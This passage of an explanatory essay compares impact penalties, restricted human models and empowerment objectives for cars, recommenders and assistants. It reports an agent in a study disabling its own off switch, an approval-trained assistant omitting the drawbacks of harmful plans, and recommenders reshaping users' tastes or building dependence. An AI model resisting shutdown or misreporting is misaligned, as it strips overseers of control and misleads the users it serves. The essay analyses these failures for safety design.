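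There is still a reason to penalize gains as well as losses. Using the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch. With two of their distance measures, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in what it could achieve, but not when the penalty counted any difference. Staying on probably counted as a gain over the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone didn't discourage it. A courtesy term also counts only losses, so it wouldn't penalize an assistant for making itself indispensable as long as its users were no worse off by the designer's measure.

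A penalty can also stop a system from doing its job. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no task reward reduced success to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the task reward and penalizing only what a system does, never what it fails to do. Ignoring omissions doesn't suit a car, which can crash because it fails to steer, or an assistant trained on approval. In the simulations described earlier, one such assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful plans.

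### Restricting the human model

Leaving people's reactions out of the plan works when the system can do its job without them. A recommender may lose little by planning as if tastes were fixed, because the documentary fan can enjoy tonight's film with unchanged tastes. But a car in dense traffic may get stuck if it plans as if other drivers won't react to it.

But whether the restriction is practical depends more on the task than on the type of machine. A restricted car would drive normally on an empty motorway, while some teaching or recommendation software would be as hampered as the car would be in traffic. A language tutor that planned as if its pupils never learned anything would predict no benefit from teaching them.

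An assistant trained on ratings may have no separate model of its users to restrict, and training it only on immediate ratings wouldn't stop it from flattering them. A stricter rule against persuasion would also stop it from urging someone to see a doctor.

Even when designers can restrict the model, they have to decide which effects to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes in their simulated recommender, but not users' loyalty, which affected how often they came back. They reason that a system may fairly build loyalty by providing a good service. A capable system might also build it by making people dependent.

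The default must also be independent of what the system does, or the incentive returns. If a company estimated how tastes develop "naturally" from logs of its own recommender, the shifts the recommender caused this year would become part of next year's default. An auditor would need access to the code and the data to detect this, because users' tastes can drift whether or not the system has an incentive to change them.

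### Rewarding empowerment

Empowerment does not depend on what people want, so equally distinct options are interchangeable under it. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem for an agent's own empowerment. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty for losing empowerment would not apply. A recommender could likewise replace four documentaries with four quiz clips and still leave the fan with 2 bits of choice.

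The objective also discourages an assistant from blocking betting sites for a gambler who asks it to. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant stops when it reaches a decision. This is sensible for code, but someone who asks whether to leave a job wants help with the decision itself.

A researcher can easily check the result on a small grid by counting the positions each person can reach, but checking is harder in an office. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This gives the manager more flexibility and the rest of the team less, so an auditor who looked only at the manager's options would find nothing wrong.

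### Simulating seconds and years

A simulator can predict the next five seconds of traffic with and without a merge, but nobody can reliably predict five years of a person's life with and without an assistant. Lindner and colleagues explain that when small disturbances grow, almost any action makes the world very different from the baseline. A penalty on that difference then discourages nearly everything the system could do. They mention that Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories.

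A randomised trial makes a similar comparison with real people. If a company withholds an assistant from a random group for a year, the difference between the groups estimates the assistant's average effect. But if the assistant leaves half its users 10 points better off and half 10 points worse off, the average effect is zero. A trial can help an auditor detect widespread harm, but it can't give the training software a baseline for each user.

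The length of the interaction matters more than whether the machine is a car or an assistant. A car that meets the same driver for months may change what the driver expects from other cars, which a five-second simulation can't capture. But when an assistant helps with one email, it may be possible to predict fairly well what the user would have sent without help.

### When people adapt to the remedy

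Errors in the human model can undermine a courtesy term, a shift penalty or an empowerment objective. Restricting the model avoids some of these errors. A car that never relies on other drivers braking for it doesn't need to predict whether they will, and a recommender that treats tastes as fixed doesn't need to predict how its posts will change them. But the car still needs to predict where other drivers are heading, and the recommender still needs to predict what the user likes now.

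People can also adapt to a restricted system. Drivers who learn that a car never counts on them to yield can push in, as they did at the one-lane bridge, and the car may then wait longer for a gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt to repeated disempowerment, but their experiments kept the bystander's way of behaving fixed, so the results don't show whether bystanders would find ways around the assistant or give up.

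### Strangers and customers

Unlike the driver behind the gap, who may meet the merging car for only a few seconds, the user of an assistant usually chose it, can give it instructions and can stop using it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a system could ask for feedback when it predicts a large impact, instead of incurring a penalty. An assistant could ask whether someone wants help to smoke less, and agreement would distinguish that change from one nobody requested. A merging car has no time to ask, so its designers have to rely on traffic rules and general expectations about how drivers treat each other.

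A user's permission becomes weaker evidence that a system's influence is acceptable as the system changes that user. A documentary fan may renew a subscription with tastes that the system has changed since they signed up. Being able to leave also protects people only from harm they notice. A stranger who meets the system briefly is in some ways a better judge, because the system has had little chance to change that person's standards.

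Users also can't give permission on behalf of everyone their assistant affects. Someone who receives a hostile message that an assistant drafted is in much the same position as the driver behind the gap. A courtesy term could help here, since the recipient's standards probably haven't changed and the designer may need to consider effects only a few days ahead. The assistant would still need a reasonable estimate of how much the message would harm the recipient, which the user's approval can't provide.
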